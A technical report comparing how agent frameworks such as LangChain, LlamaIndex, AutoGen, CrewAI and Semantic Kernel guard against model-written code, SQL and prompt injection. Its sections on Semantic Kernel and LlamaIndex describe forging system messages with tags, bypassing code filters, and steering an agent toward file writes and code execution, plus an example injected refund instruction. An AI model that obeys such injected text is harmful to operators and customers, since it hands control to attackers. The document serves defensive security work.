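In June 2024, LangChain moved risky code without making it any safer. Its community package, a collection of add-ons mostly for outside services, included a tool that ran Python. Security scanners flagged the package because the tool used `exec`, Python's command for running code. *Remove Python REPL from community*, by Yurtsev and Friis, deleted the tool and directed developers to the copy in `langchain_experimental`. Yurtsev and Friis wrote that the tool was behaving as expected, posed no "actual security risk", and was being removed only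 to satisfy blanket security policies. Developers could restore it by changing one line.

The 2023 move did more, because it took the code out of the package that most people install. Until then, everyone who installed LangChain got PALChain. Developers and automated systems downloaded `langchain-experimental` 2,525,202 times in the month to mid-June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages. pepy.tech's *langchain* lists 159 million downloads of the main package over 30 days in about November 2026. The months and the counting services differ, but the experimental package clearly reaches only a small fraction of LangChain installations, roughly 2%.

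That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because most programs that had PALChain installed but didn't use it were never at risk from its flaws. The benefit depends on how many developers stopped using the risky components, or never started, because of the move. The download figures don't show this, since they include automated builds, which may download the same package many times a day, and people who wanted only the anonymizer or some other harmless feature.

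The package is widely downloaded despite its experimental label. An earlier, undated count in *Package Usage*, on the French government site code.gouv.fr, gives 1,278,643 downloads a month, about half the 2026 figure. Ecosyste.ms also lists 51 packages and 208 code repositories that depend on it. A developer who installs one of those packages may get `langchain-experimental` without choosing it, although its agents still require the `allow_dangerous_code` setting.

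Meanwhile, LangChain has been phasing out the langchain_experimental package. Around September 2025 the maintainers removed it from the library's reference documentation. CodSpeed's *remove langchain_experimental from api reference* lists the change under the working name "do_not_feature_experimental". By June 2026 they had archived the code, and the front page carried both the old danger warning and a notice that the package was being discontinued. The package had received little maintenance for some time. Ecosyste.ms lists 36 changes since it got its own repository in September 2024, ten of them made by an automated tool, and gives an average of about a year to close a reported issue.

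Archiving the package makes sense if it persuades developers to stop using it, but those who keep using it can no longer expect fixes for new flaws. Some will keep using it for a long time, given that LangChain 0.1.11, an early 2024 version of the main package, was still among that package's three most downloaded versions in late 2026. Anyone who has kept a version of `langchain-experimental` from that period also lacks the opt-in.

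The experimental label probably reduced accidental exposure, since developers now have to install a package and set an argument before a model can run Python through these components. For developers who wanted the feature anyway, it mostly moved the same risk to another package and made them responsible for it. A search of public code for `allow_dangerous_code=True` would show how many projects have accepted that risk, but not how many run the code in a sandbox.

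## LlamaIndex and AutoGen: running code and queries written by the model

Like LangChain, LlamaIndex had a feature that answered questions about tables by running Python written by a model. This feature was also moved to an experimental package, but it never got an argument like `allow_dangerous_code`. AutoGen, from Microsoft Research, ran such code in isolation by default.

### Why a data library runs code at all

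Suppose the furniture retailer has a table with last year's revenue for each of its 30,000 products, and a manager asks which product earned the most. Sending the whole table to the model would be slow and expensive, and the model might misread a long column of numbers. An ordinary program finds the highest number quickly and without error, so LlamaIndex asks the model to write a short program and runs it on the table. It has one engine that uses Python for tables in the application's memory and another that uses SQL for databases.

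For the Python engine, the developer loads the table with pandas and passes it to `PandasQueryEngine`. According to the guide, LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine*, and the source code in LlamaIndex's *Pandas*, a question then goes through four steps:

1. The engine puts the column names and the first five rows into a prompt, along with the manager's question and an instruction to reply only with Python code.
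2. The model replies with something like `df['product'][df['revenue'].idxmax()]`, which finds the row with the highest revenue and looks up the product's name.
3. The library checks this code with a filter and runs it.
4. The engine returns the result, such as "oak bookcase". If the developer has asked for a full sentence, a second call to the model writes one.

Nobody approves the code between the second and third steps. By default the engine doesn't display the code either, although it stores a copy with the answer.

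### Why the pandas filter kept failing

The filter in the third step has a history much like PALChain's. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023) reports that in LlamaIndex 0.7.13 and earlier, a remote attacker could run arbitrary code through the pandas engine. Ecosyste.ms' *llama-index vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. The maintainers fixed it, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-397* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a way to bypass the fix. This second flaw, CVE-2024-3098, also scored 9.8. The filter rejected code containing underscores, which appear in the names of many of Python's special attributes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-396* (2026) describes another bypass, CVE-2024-3271, that worked without underscores.

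The second of these bypasses affected versions before 0.10.24, according to Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting llama-index package, versions [,0.10.24)* (2024). LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog* dates that version to March 26, 2024, and lists "stricter interpreter constraints" for the pandas engine. The same release also loosened the engine's restrictions by letting the model's code call pandas functions directly. On the LlamaIndex community forum, one user complained that the engine could not reach the pandas function that converts text to numbers, and upgrading solved the problem.

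In the same thread, a maintainer said that the engine would soon move to `llama-index-experimental` because it allowed arbitrary code execution and the security issues were "a pain". LlamaIndex moved it in version 0.10.29, on April 13, 2024, and listed the move as a breaking change in the changelog. Developers who upgraded had to install the new package and change an import line.

The move did not fix the filter. In August 2024, *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), by the security company HiddenLayer, described another weakness, with a score of 7.8. The filter let the model's code import nine libraries, three of which are small parts of Python itself. The other six include pandas, which can read and write files and open pickle files, the format that led PyTorch to change its default. HiddenLayer showed that text planted in a table could lead the model to write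 harmful code that the filter allowed.

An allowlist helps only if the items on it are narrow. Semantic Kernel's repaired search feature permits individual operations, while LlamaIndex's filter permitted whole libraries, including functions that aren't needed for a query such as finding a best-selling bookcase.

LlamaIndex told HiddenLayer on the day of the report that its security policy exempted experimental code from CVEs because the risk was already known, and that the documentation and code carried prominent warnings. In a copy of its *Security Policy* archived in March 2025, LlamaIndex also excludes the package from bounties, as LangChain's policy did, and says it will mark bug reports about the package as "interesting or waste of time".

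The current guide warns clearly near the top that arbitrary code execution is possible, and advises against production use without "heavy sandboxing or virtual machines". But the sample code below the warning runs the engine with no sandbox. The package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is less clear about the danger. It describes experimental features as "more volatile" and says they may move to the core library once they stabilise.

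### SQL queries and database permissions

LlamaIndex kept its main SQL engine, `NLSQLTableQueryEngine`, in the core library. If the retailer's table is in a database, the engine gives the model the names of the tables and columns, and the model might write:

`SELECT product FROM sales ORDER BY revenue DESC LIMIT 1`

The engine sends this query to the database through the developer's connection and has the model turn the result into a sentence. The source code in LlamaIndex's *NL SQL table* shows that the engine runs the query by default, but a developer can set `sql_only=True` to get the query without running it.

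Parameterised queries don't help here because, as Microsoft (2026) points out, the model writes the entire command. The developer can still restrict the application's access to the database. For example, the retailer could give the application a database account that can read the sales table but can't change it or open the table of staff salaries. The database would enforce those limits whatever the model wrote, so they are much more reliable than a filter that tries to recognise bad code.

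LlamaIndex recommends this approach in the engine's source code, in the introductory guide *Structured Data*, and in the *Text-to-SQL Guide (Query Engine + Retriever)*. The same note appears in all three and calls arbitrary SQL queries a security risk, suggesting "restricted roles, read-only databases, sandboxing, etc." None of the engine's settings makes it read-only, and the text-to-SQL guide doesn't show how to create a restricted account. The guide's sample code uses one connection to create the table, fill it and answer questions, so the model's queries run with permission to write. That is harmless in a tutorial with six cities in a temporary database, but the Android experiments suggest that many developers would copy the code and skip the advice.

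The guide does tell developers to name the tables they want to query, but its stated reason is that a full description of a large database might not fit in the prompt. The setting controls which tables the prompt describes. If the model generates a query for an unlisted table such as `salaries`, only the account's permissions will block the query.

A library can also make its SQL tool read-only by default. CrewAI used to offer only similar advice with its tool, recommending a read-only account. According to CrewAI's *Changelog*, the maintainers made the tool read-only by default in a test release on April 10, 2026. CrewAI's *NL2SQL Tool* explains that the tool now accepts only four types of statement, all for reading or describing data, and returns an error for anything else unless the developer sets `allow_dml=True`. *Natural language (NLSQL)*, from the database company CrateDB, repeats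 LlamaIndex's warning word for word, but CrateDB's tool also blocks everything except `SELECT` statements by default.

A read-only default would have prevented some damage from LlamaIndex's engine with little inconvenience, since most questions about a table don't require changing it. Even with that default, a `SELECT` query can still read another customer's orders or tie up the database. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-86* (2026) covers a LlamaIndex add-on for the text-to-SQL tool Vanna, in which an untrusted user's prompt could trigger queries that exhausted the server's processor or memory.

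Other advisories involve more serious damage. GitLab's *CVE-2024-12909* (2025) reports that an attacker could use SQL to run code on the server through LlamaIndex's finance chatbot template. In another LlamaIndex engine, JSONalyze, which runs SQL on a temporary in-memory database, a prompt injection could create files and crash the application. The vulnerability database GCVE scores that flaw 7.1. JSONalyze is now in the experimental package too. None of these three advisories is about `NLSQLTableQueryEngine`, which is designed to run whatever the model writes.

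Permissions also can't catch a wrong answer. In the text-to-SQL guide's example, a user asks how many cities are in the US. The model may search for "US" and miss every row labeled "United States". Microsoft is more concerned about such confident mistakes than about deleted tables, which it thinks sensible security policies can mostly prevent.

### Optional filters for personal data

LlamaIndex has optional filters that mask personal data in retrieved passages before they enter the prompt. It also has a separate package for connecting to Guardrails AI, a toolkit of ready-made checks on model output. Developers have to add these themselves, and neither appears in the sample code for the pandas and SQL engines.

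The privacy filters would not help with the pandas engine, because it copies the first five rows into the prompt instead of retrieving passages. If those rows contain customers' names and addresses, the model provider receives them, so the developer has to remove these columns before creating the engine.

### AutoGen's switch to Docker

AutoGen needed a safe default more than LlamaIndex did, because developers using it could run a model's code without choosing to. In an early AutoGen program, one agent typically wrote code and another, the `UserProxyAgent`, ran it. Code execution was on by default, and the code ran on the same machine as AutoGen, which was usually a personal laptop for beginners.

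The maintainers changed this in version 0.2.8, which they announced in AutoGen's *Code execution in docker* (January 2024). Docker runs software in containers, which are isolated from the rest of the computer and have their own files. In the announcement's example, a user asks for a chart of two companies' share prices, and AutoGen starts a container, runs the model's code in it and then shuts it down. If Docker isn't running, the program stops with an error.

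The maintainers explained that new users could easily overlook the risks of running code locally. They also acknowledged that not everyone would care, especially when first trying AutoGen, and provided several ways to opt out. A developer can turn off code execution altogether, set `use_docker` to `False` for one agent, or set the environment variable `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER` to `False` for all of them. The last option is convenient, but an environment variable is part of the computer's configuration, so a colleague who reads the program may not realise that the isolation is off.

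If AutoGen is already inside a container, it departs from the default and runs the model's code there instead of starting another one. This protects the host computer, but the code may be able to read the application's files and passwords.

Starting a second container from inside the first has drawbacks too. In *Add code interpreter tool to safely run untrusted code in wasm sandboxes*, a March 2026 discussion among AutoGen users, one developer described running agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The developer wrote that giving the agents enough privileges to start their own containers "defeats the whole point of isolation". The proposal in the discussion was a lighter sandbox that starts with no access to files or the network.

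AutoGen's *Command Line Code Executor* describes a way to run code that was added in later 0.2 versions, in which the developer chooses between `DockerCommandLineCodeExecutor` and `LocalCommandLineCodeExecutor`. AG2's *code execution*, from a project that split off from AutoGen, describes the same choice and advises against local execution in production. Developers who write their own code must name the local component to use it, but those who copy an example get whichever component it uses, so the examples matter more than they did in version 0.2.8.

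Docker also isolates only the code that AutoGen sends to it. In June 2026, Microsoft described a flaw in a development build of AutoGen Studio, a visual tool for building prototypes. If an agent opened a malicious web page, the page could start programs on the developer's computer, outside any container. The maintainers fixed the flaw before it reached a packaged release. Microsoft notes that AutoGen Studio is a research prototype whose defaults are meant for quick experiments, not secure deployment.

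### CrewAI's fallback to a weaker sandbox

Developers using CrewAI had to turn on code execution, either by setting `allow_code_execution=True` or by adding the Code Interpreter Tool to an agent. The tool also ran code in Docker by default, but if it couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code in a restricted Python environment on the same machine. This fallback relied on a list of blocked modules, the approach that had already failed in PALChain.

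It failed here too because the list omitted a module that let code escape, according to *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. An attacker who could influence the agent through a prompt injection could then run code on the computer itself. Yarden Porat, of the security company Cyata, found the problem.

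It is debatable whether the fallback was silent. The documentation for CrewAI's *CodeInterpreterTool* described it, and the tool printed the type of environment it had chosen to standard output. But that line is easy to miss among many others on a server, where nobody may be watching. In its statement to CERT/CC, CrewAI used the phrase "silent fallback" and accepted that code might run with less isolation than users expected.

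The failure was also likely to appear in production, after testing. A developer might test the agent on a laptop with Docker and see the code run safely in a container. The production server might not have Docker, or Docker could crash there months later. The agent would keep answering questions, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

CrewAI first said it would block more modules and consider an option to stop when Docker was missing. In version 1.14.0, on April 7, 2026, it removed the tool, and it now directs developers to outside sandbox services. Upgrading removes the fallback, but developers then have to choose and set up a service.

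### What happens to a developer who reads nothing

Some developers copy a few lines of code, see that they work and never open the documentation. The table shows what each design does for these developers.

| Feature | Where the model's code or query runs | What the developer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex pandas engine | On the application's machine, after a weak filter | The word "experimental" in the package name |
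| LlamaIndex SQL engine | In the database, with all the account's permissions | Nothing |
| AutoGen 0.2.8 | In a container | An error if Docker isn't running |
| CrewAI's code tool before removal | In a container, or in a weak sandbox if Docker is missing | A line of output |
| CrewAI's SQL tool since April 2026 | In the database, for reading only | An error if the model tries to change data |

LlamaIndex's written warnings are accurate, and a developer who follows them will be better protected than one who relies on CrewAI's check of SQL statements. But they protect only developers who read them and then implement the precautions themselves.

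For a careful developer, CrewAI's silent fallback when Docker is down may be worse than LlamaIndex's documented warning that there is no sandbox. Someone who reads that CrewAI uses Docker may decide that the agent can safely handle text from strangers, and would be wrong whenever Docker was down.

AutoGen's approach works best for users who don't read the documentation, because the model's code either runs in a container or produces an error. Its weakness, as with PyTorch's new default, is that the quickest way to remove the error is to turn off the protection. It is unknown how many AutoGen users did this, but those who changed the setting in their code had at least seen that there was a choice.

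## Semantic Kernel: treating inserted text as unsafe by default

AutoGen's Docker default limits the damage a model's code can do. Semantic Kernel's protective default applies earlier, when the library inserts a customer's text into the prompt. Since August 2024, Microsoft's policy has been to treat that text as unsafe unless the developer decides to trust it.

### How a template becomes a list of messages

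A chat model receives a list of messages, each with a role. The system message contains the system prompt, user messages contain what the person typed, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies. Providers train their models to give the system message priority, so anyone who can write a system message has more control over the model than an ordinary user.

With Semantic Kernel, a developer can write all of these messages as a single template, which is a text with slots for the parts that change. The refund agent's template might have the retailer's instructions between two tags that mark a system message, then a slot written `{{$ticket}}` between two tags that mark a user message. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) and Microsoft's *Enhanced templating in Semantic Kernel for Python* (2024) describe how the library processes such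 a template:

1. It fills each slot with the current value, such as the customer's ticket. A slot can also call a function, which might fetch an email or run a search.
2. It reads the finished text with a parser for XML, a format that marks up text with tags in angle brackets. The parser turns each pair of message tags into a separate message with the role given in the tag.
3. It converts the messages into the provider's format, which differs between OpenAI and Google, for example.

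Older text-completion services have no roles, so they receive the finished text directly.

The parser processes a tag the same way no matter who wrote it. Before the 2024 change, a customer could submit a ticket containing a tag that closed the user message and another that opened a system message. The parser would then produce an empty user message followed by a system message in the customer's words, and the model would receive those words as if the retailer had written them. An attacker could do the same through an email that the agent reads. Microsoft also shows how a different tag could add an image from an attacker's web address to a user message.

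Forged messages are much easier to prevent than prompt injection in general, because an XML parser, unlike a language model, has a fixed rule for separating instructions from data. Semantic Kernel's maintainers could therefore prevent forged messages completely.

### What HTML encoding changes

The fix is HTML encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML and XML with harmless codes. Suppose a customer puts a word in angle brackets for emphasis:

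| | Text of the ticket |
|---|---|
| Before encoding | `The <small> lamp & its shade arrived broken` |
| After encoding | `The &lt;small&gt; lamp &amp; its shade arrived broken` |

A parser would treat `<small>` in the first version as the start of a tag, but it finds only text in the second. After the parser divides the prompt into messages, the library decodes the ticket, so the model receives what the customer originally wrote. If the ticket contains a forged system message, the model still receives the forged tags, but inside a user message.

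Encoding protects the boundaries between messages but doesn't block harmful instructions inside them. If a ticket contains a plain-English instruction to ignore the agent's rules and refund $1,000, the model receives it unchanged. Encoding stops only prompt injection attacks that depend on tags, which is narrower protection than the title of Microsoft's 2024 post implies.

In addition to encoding, Microsoft's policy calls for developers to be able to connect tools such as Prompt Shields, a classifier that looks for injections. Microsoft (2025) says its own defences against indirect injection include hardened system prompts, detection tools and Spotlighting, a technique that marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions.

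### Turning the encoding off

Some developers need the parser to read tags in inserted text. The retailer might keep its system message in a variable, tags included, so that several agents can share it. For such cases, developers can set `AllowDangerouslySetContent` to `true` at one of three levels:

| Where the developer sets it | What the library stops encoding |
|---|---|
| One input variable | That variable |
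| One template | The results of functions called in the template |
| The template factory, which creates templates | Everything inserted into the templates it creates |

The first option is the safest, because the retailer can trust its own instructions while the library still encodes the ticket. The second is less precise. If a template calls one function that returns the retailer's instructions and another that reads customers' emails, the retailer can't trust one function without trusting the other. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that it would let developers trust specific functions, but its *YAML schema reference for Semantic Kernel prompts* still lists a single setting for all the functions in a template. The third option restores the library's behavior from before the change.

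Microsoft's sample code for the first option is risky to copy because it marks the variables holding the system message and the user's input as trusted. This is harmless in the sample, where the input is a fixed question about Seattle. But a developer who replaces that question with customer input turns off encoding where it is most needed.

Microsoft's training lesson *Understand prompt injections* repeats this sample and adds another problem. Its C# examples use Semantic Kernel's templates, but its Python examples build the prompt with ordinary string formatting. The lesson explains that automatic encoding prevents the forged message. This is true in C#, but the Python code never calls the library, so a developer who copies it gets no encoding.

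### One setting, two names

The setting was named `AllowUnsafeContent` in the 2024 post and is now named `AllowDangerouslySetContent` in Microsoft's .NET reference, *PromptTemplateConfig Class*. In Microsoft's training module, the lesson uses the new name, but the correct answer in the quiz still uses the old one. The Korean edition of the official documentation, *채팅 프롬프트에서 프롬프트 삽입 공격으로부터 보호*, also uses the old name and marks its Python and Java sections as "coming soon".

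The wrong name probably does little direct harm in C#, because code that uses a nonexistent property doesn't compile. It mainly affects code reviewers. Someone who learned the old name from the quiz and searches a company's code for it will find nothing, even if developers have turned off the encoding in dozens of places.

The schema reference has a more confusing mistake. It describes the setting for input variables as "whether to handle the variable value as potential dangerous content", with a default of `false`. Read literally, the library treats the text as safe by default, and `true` makes it treat the text as potentially dangerous. A tip below the description correctly states that `true` makes the library treat the value as safe. The tip also recommends leaving the setting at `false` for chat models, though `true` can be acceptable for other services, such as image generators.

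### The gap for complex arguments

For its first year, the default did not cover everything developers inserted. Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025) explains that the library encoded only strings (plain text), not collections or objects with several fields.

The refund agent could easily pass such an object to its template, for example a customer record with a first name, last name and address. A customer could then have forged a message by typing message tags into the last-name field, even with every default unchanged. The 2024 post said that Semantic Kernel would encode "all inserted content", so a developer who read it would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

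Microsoft closed the gap in August 2025 by making the library throw an error when a developer passes a complex argument with encoding on. It chose an error because the library can't reliably encode nested fields without corrupting data or missing something. To avoid the error, the developer has to encode each field by hand and set `AllowDangerouslySetContent` to `true` for that variable so the library doesn't encode it again.

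The error message describes both steps, but the second alone is enough to make the program run. A hurried developer can therefore skip the encoding and return to the old, unsafe behavior. Even if the developer does both steps, a colleague can later add a "delivery notes" field to the trusted customer record without encoding it, and no error will appear.

The change also made the setting less useful as a warning sign. Before August 2025, `AllowDangerouslySetContent = true` meant someone had decided to trust the text. It now also appears in programs whose developers followed Microsoft's instructions and encoded every field. A reviewer has to read the surrounding code to know whether the text was trusted or encoded.

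### Rashidi's test of HTML encoding

In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested how much HTML encoding protects a prompt. Handlebars is a general templating language that Semantic Kernel supports alongside its own. It encodes values in double braces and inserts values in triple braces unchanged. Rashidi compared the two using seven styles of attack text. One was a plain instruction, and the other six also imitated the markers that various chat formats use to separate roles.

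In the first part of the study, which involved no model, Rashidi encoded each attack text and counted how many kinds of role marker came through unchanged. Handlebars rewrites angle brackets, quotation marks and a few other characters, but not square brackets, colons or hash signs. Markers made with angle brackets therefore never stayed intact, while role names followed by a colon always did.

In the second part, Rashidi sent the attacks to four models in 16 scenarios, including customer support and email triage. Each prompt had a task, a secret and an instruction never to reveal the secret. Some attacks tried to make the model drop the task and print a code word, while others tried to extract the secret. Three repetitions and some attack-free trials as a check brought the total to 5,760 trials, which cost $1.63. No attack-free trial produced the code word or the secret.

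The table shows the survival rates from the first part and the success of task hijacking against GPT-4o mini, the model with the clearest differences.

| Style of attack text | Role markers that survived encoding | Hijacked without encoding | Hijacked with encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no markers | None to test | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Role names with colons | 100% | 100% | 100% |
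| Llama 2 format | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML, an OpenAI format | 0% | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 format | 0% | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | 0% | 94% | 75% |

Across all seven styles, encoding reduced the hijacking rate for GPT-4o mini from 68% to 54%. Almost all of the drop came from the styles whose markers encoding altered. Each style's figure comes from only 16 scenarios, repeated with identical prompts, so the drop for XML tags, for example, could be much larger or smaller in practice. GPT-4o mini revealed the secret 13% of the time with or without encoding.

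The choice of model mattered far more than encoding. Neither kind of attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, with or without encoding. GPT-4.1 mini followed the hijacking instruction in 96% of trials without encoding and 94% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These are small or old models by the standards of late 2026. Rashidi also used fixed attack texts, and an attacker who kept adjusting the wording might do better against Claude Haiku 4.5.

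### How far the result applies to Semantic Kernel

Rashidi used pybars3, a Python version of Handlebars, instead of running Semantic Kernel. The study sent the finished template to the model as one user message, so the developer's instructions and the attacker's text had the same role. Rashidi states that Semantic Kernel does the same with its Handlebars templates, but according to Microsoft's documentation, the library splits the finished template into messages with separate roles for chat models.

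Because of this difference, the percentages could be too high or too low for Semantic Kernel. The retailer's instructions would be in a real system message, which should make them harder to override. But the library also decodes the customer's text before sending it, so the model would receive every role marker intact, including those that Rashidi's encoding had scrambled. Some models might still treat a marker inside a user message as real. Only a test of the library itself would show which effect is larger.

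The first part of the study is more reliable, because it depends only on which characters HTML encoding changes. Encoding protects the prompt when the parser looks for angle brackets, as Semantic Kernel's does, but can't be expected to when a system recognises roles in some other way. Rashidi expects the danger to be greater with locally run models whose software treats such markers as real role changes, but did not test any.

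Semantic Kernel's maintainers had considered characters other than angle brackets. GitHub's *Net* describes a fix for forged messages in Liquid, another template language the library supports. In a crossed-out passage, an earlier design would also have replaced every colon in the inserted text, presumably because a role name followed by a colon could mark the start of a message.

Rashidi is also mistaken in calling Handlebars the library's default template format. The default is Semantic Kernel's own format, as Microsoft documents for .NET in *KernelPromptTemplateFactory Class*. Microsoft also describes that format as the default in its 2024 post on Python templates, where it introduces Handlebars as a new option. In Microsoft's .NET example, the developer has to create a Handlebars factory and set the format to "handlebars". The findings about characters still apply, but fewer Semantic Kernel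 applications use Handlebars than Rashidi's description implies.

### A search filter that ran the model's text

Microsoft's 2024 policy covered text inserted into the prompt. In May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws in how Semantic Kernel handled the model's output.

The first, CVE-2026-26030, is the flaw in the Python search feature whose list of forbidden names failed. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with the city's name. The library inserted that name between quotation marks in a line of Python without encoding it or checking it for quotation marks. It then filtered the hotels by running the line with `eval`, a function that runs text as code. An attacker who could influence the model's search term could therefore end the quotation early and add code, much as a forged ticket ended the user message early.

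Besides rejecting certain names, the library accepted only one type of Python expression and removed Python's built-in functions before running the filter. Microsoft's researchers got past these protections too, because malicious code could fit inside the permitted type of expression and reach dangerous functions without the built-in ones. In Microsoft's demonstration, a single prompt started a program on the computer running the agent.

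HTML encoding in the template would not have prevented this attack, because it did not require a forged message. An ordinary user message could cause the model to search for a strange string as the city name, and the library treated that string as safe. The search tool used this filter by default with Semantic Kernel's in-memory store, so developers who had never seen the filter's code were running it.

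MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) is the official record of the flaw and dates from February 19, 2026. It lists version 1.39.4 as the fix and, for developers who couldn't upgrade, recommended not using the in-memory store in production. It gives a severity score of 10 out of 10, while *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, gives 9.9. Both list the same underlying ratings, which produce a score of 9.9 under the standard formula.

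### A file function that the model could call by mistake

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in the .NET plugin that runs code in an isolated cloud environment. The plugin's helper functions for moving files in and out of that environment are meant for the developer's own code.

In .NET, a developer makes a function available to the model by labeling it `KernelFunction`. Semantic Kernel's maintainers had accidentally put this label on the function that downloads files, so the library included it in the list of tools it sent to the model, along with a description of its arguments. One argument set where the file would be saved, and nothing restricted it. A prompt injection could lead the model to create a harmful file inside the isolated environment and then save it on the application's computer, in a place where the operating system would later run it.

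The file upload function had a similar problem in both .NET and Python. It accepted any location, so an injection could be used to copy passwords or keys from the application's computer into the isolated environment.

In version 1.71.0, the maintainers removed the label and added a check on the destination folder for developers who call the download function themselves. Microsoft describes the similar protection for uploads as opt-in. For developers who have not yet upgraded, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) recommends using one of Semantic Kernel's filters to inspect calls to either function and permit only approved locations.

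This example shows what filters can do, but also the limits of making them opt-in. Developers would have thought to write such a filter only if they knew the model could call the download function. Few would have checked, because the function was among the tools by accident.

### Careful about prompts, careless about tool calls

Before the fixes, Semantic Kernel by default treated text from a customer very differently from text from the model, even though a customer could influence both.

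| Where the text went | Default before the fix | Default now |
|---|---|---|
| From a plain-text variable into the template | Inserted unchanged until 2024 | Encoded |
| From an object with several fields into the template | Inserted unchanged until 2025 | An error |
| From the model into the search filter | Run as Python after a weak check | Limited to permitted operations |
| From the model into the download function | Used as a file location without a check | Not possible, because the model can't call the function |

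The third and fourth rows are more serious. A forged system message can make a model say or attempt something harmful, but the application's tools still limit what the model can do. The search filter and the download function let an attacker go beyond those tools and take over the computer.

Microsoft concluded from the two flaws that developers must treat any tool argument the model can influence as "attacker-controlled input". This extends the 2024 policy from the prompt to the tool call, but it is harder to put into practice. HTML encoding works for every variable in every template because they all pass through the same parser. Tool arguments go to search filters, file systems, payment services and many other places, and what counts as dangerous input differs for each.

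### How systemic is the risk?

Microsoft cites these flaws to argue that a single vulnerability in a shared framework carries systemic risk. It compares Semantic Kernel, LangChain and CrewAI to an operating system for agents and reports finding similar vulnerabilities in frameworks from other organisations.

The two flaws support a weaker version of this argument. Both were in shared code, so developers could be exposed without making a mistake themselves. But neither flaw affected every Semantic Kernel application. The first required the Python version, the search tool and the in-memory store in its default configuration, and the second required the .NET version with the plugin for running code. Semantic Kernel's more than 27,000 GitHub stars indicate interest but don't show how many applications met these conditions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in the assessments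 it added to both CVE records in February 2026.

Shared code also makes repairs easier, because developers could fix both flaws by upgrading, without redesigning their agents. If each company had written its own search filter, some would have made the same mistake and had no maintainer to correct it. But the fix only helps those who upgrade, and upgrading doesn't show whether an attacker got in earlier. Microsoft therefore advises companies to check the period when they ran a vulnerable version, and provides search queries for finding suspicious activity on the computer running an agent.

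### What Microsoft Agent Framework has kept

Microsoft now has a successor to both Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. *Microsoft Agent Framework* (Ayswarrya G, 2026) dates version 1.0 of the new library to April 3, 2026. It is unclear whether this version has an equivalent of Semantic Kernel's templates, which automatically encode inserted text.

On GitHub, christianarg wrote in *Semantic Kernel prompt template syntax* that their team used the templates in many agents, especially for the built-in protection against prompt injection. The user assumed that Agent Framework would not support the templates and asked Microsoft for a quick answer so that the team could at least avoid them in new projects. Mark Wallace, who wrote Microsoft's 2024 post on encoding, asked how the team used the templates but did not commit to keeping them.

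Dropping the templates would not necessarily make applications less safe. Semantic Kernel needs encoding because its templates mark roles with tags in the text. If a developer instead creates the system and user messages as separate objects in code, a customer has no message tags to forge.

The danger is that developers will replace the old templates with ordinary string formatting, which christianarg mentioned as a possible way to rewrite the agents. This is safe enough if the customer's ticket goes into a user message. But a developer used to putting everything into one template might insert the ticket into the agent's instructions. The ticket would then be part of the system message, and the customer wouldn't need to forge anything to get it there.

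The documentation for `IChatClient`, Microsoft's general .NET interface for chat models, leaves protection against prompt injection to the developer. A change on GitHub added a note that applications must consider this risk and are "expected to implement appropriate protections" unless a particular implementation documents its own.

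## LangChain 1.x: safety checks as optional middleware

LangChain also leaves most protection against prompt injection to the application developer. Since version 1.0, it has offered fixed points in the agent's loop where developers can attach guardrails, along with some ready-made guardrails, but none of these runs unless the developer adds it.

### Six places to attach a check

According to LangChain's *Agent Middleware*, earlier versions of LangChain let developers customise the agent's loop through many settings, which often depended on one another and were hard to combine. Version 1.0 introduced middleware to solve that problem.

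LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes six hooks, the points where middleware can run. The right-hand column applies them to the furniture retailer's refund agent.

| Hook | When it runs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `before_agent` | Once, when a request arrives | Reject an abusive ticket |
| `before_model` | Before each model call | Screen the order record a tool has just returned |
| `wrap_model_call` | Around each model call | Try again after an error |
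| `after_model` | After each model response | Inspect the tool calls the model proposes |
| `wrap_tool_call` | Around each tool call | Compare a refund with the payment records |
| `after_agent` | Once, when the agent has finished | Check the final reply |

A check at the wrong hook can miss a problem or run too late to prevent it. Middleware at `before_agent` can check the ticket but not the order's delivery notes, where an attacker may have planted instructions. Middleware at `after_agent` can rewrite the reply, but only after the refund has gone out. A rule about refunds fits best at `wrap_tool_call`, where the middleware receives the proposed call and a function that would carry it out. If the amount exceeds what the customer paid, the middleware can return an error to the model without running that function.

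LangChain advises developers not to let errors in middleware crash the agent. This is sensible for logging but risky for a guardrail, because if a moderation service goes down and the developer's code ignores the error, every reply goes out unchecked. By contrast, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a separate tool for checking agents' actions where, if the checker itself fails, the action goes to a person for review.

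### What `create_agent` includes on its own

According to LangChain's reference page, the middleware list is empty by default, so a basic agent has only the step limit and the format check on tool arguments.

`create_deep_agent`, a related LangChain function for long coding and research tasks, includes file tools, summarization of long conversations, helper agents and prompt caching by default. Prompt caching makes repeated model calls cheaper. LangChain's list of these defaults contains no personal-data check or approval step.

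LangChain's main guide to safety checks, *Guardrails*, documents two ready-made components, one for personal data and one for human approval. Yang writes that LangChain and LlamaIndex expose hooks but "ship no built-in safety semantics", which is a fair description of what runs by default but wrong about what LangChain offers.

### Detecting personal data

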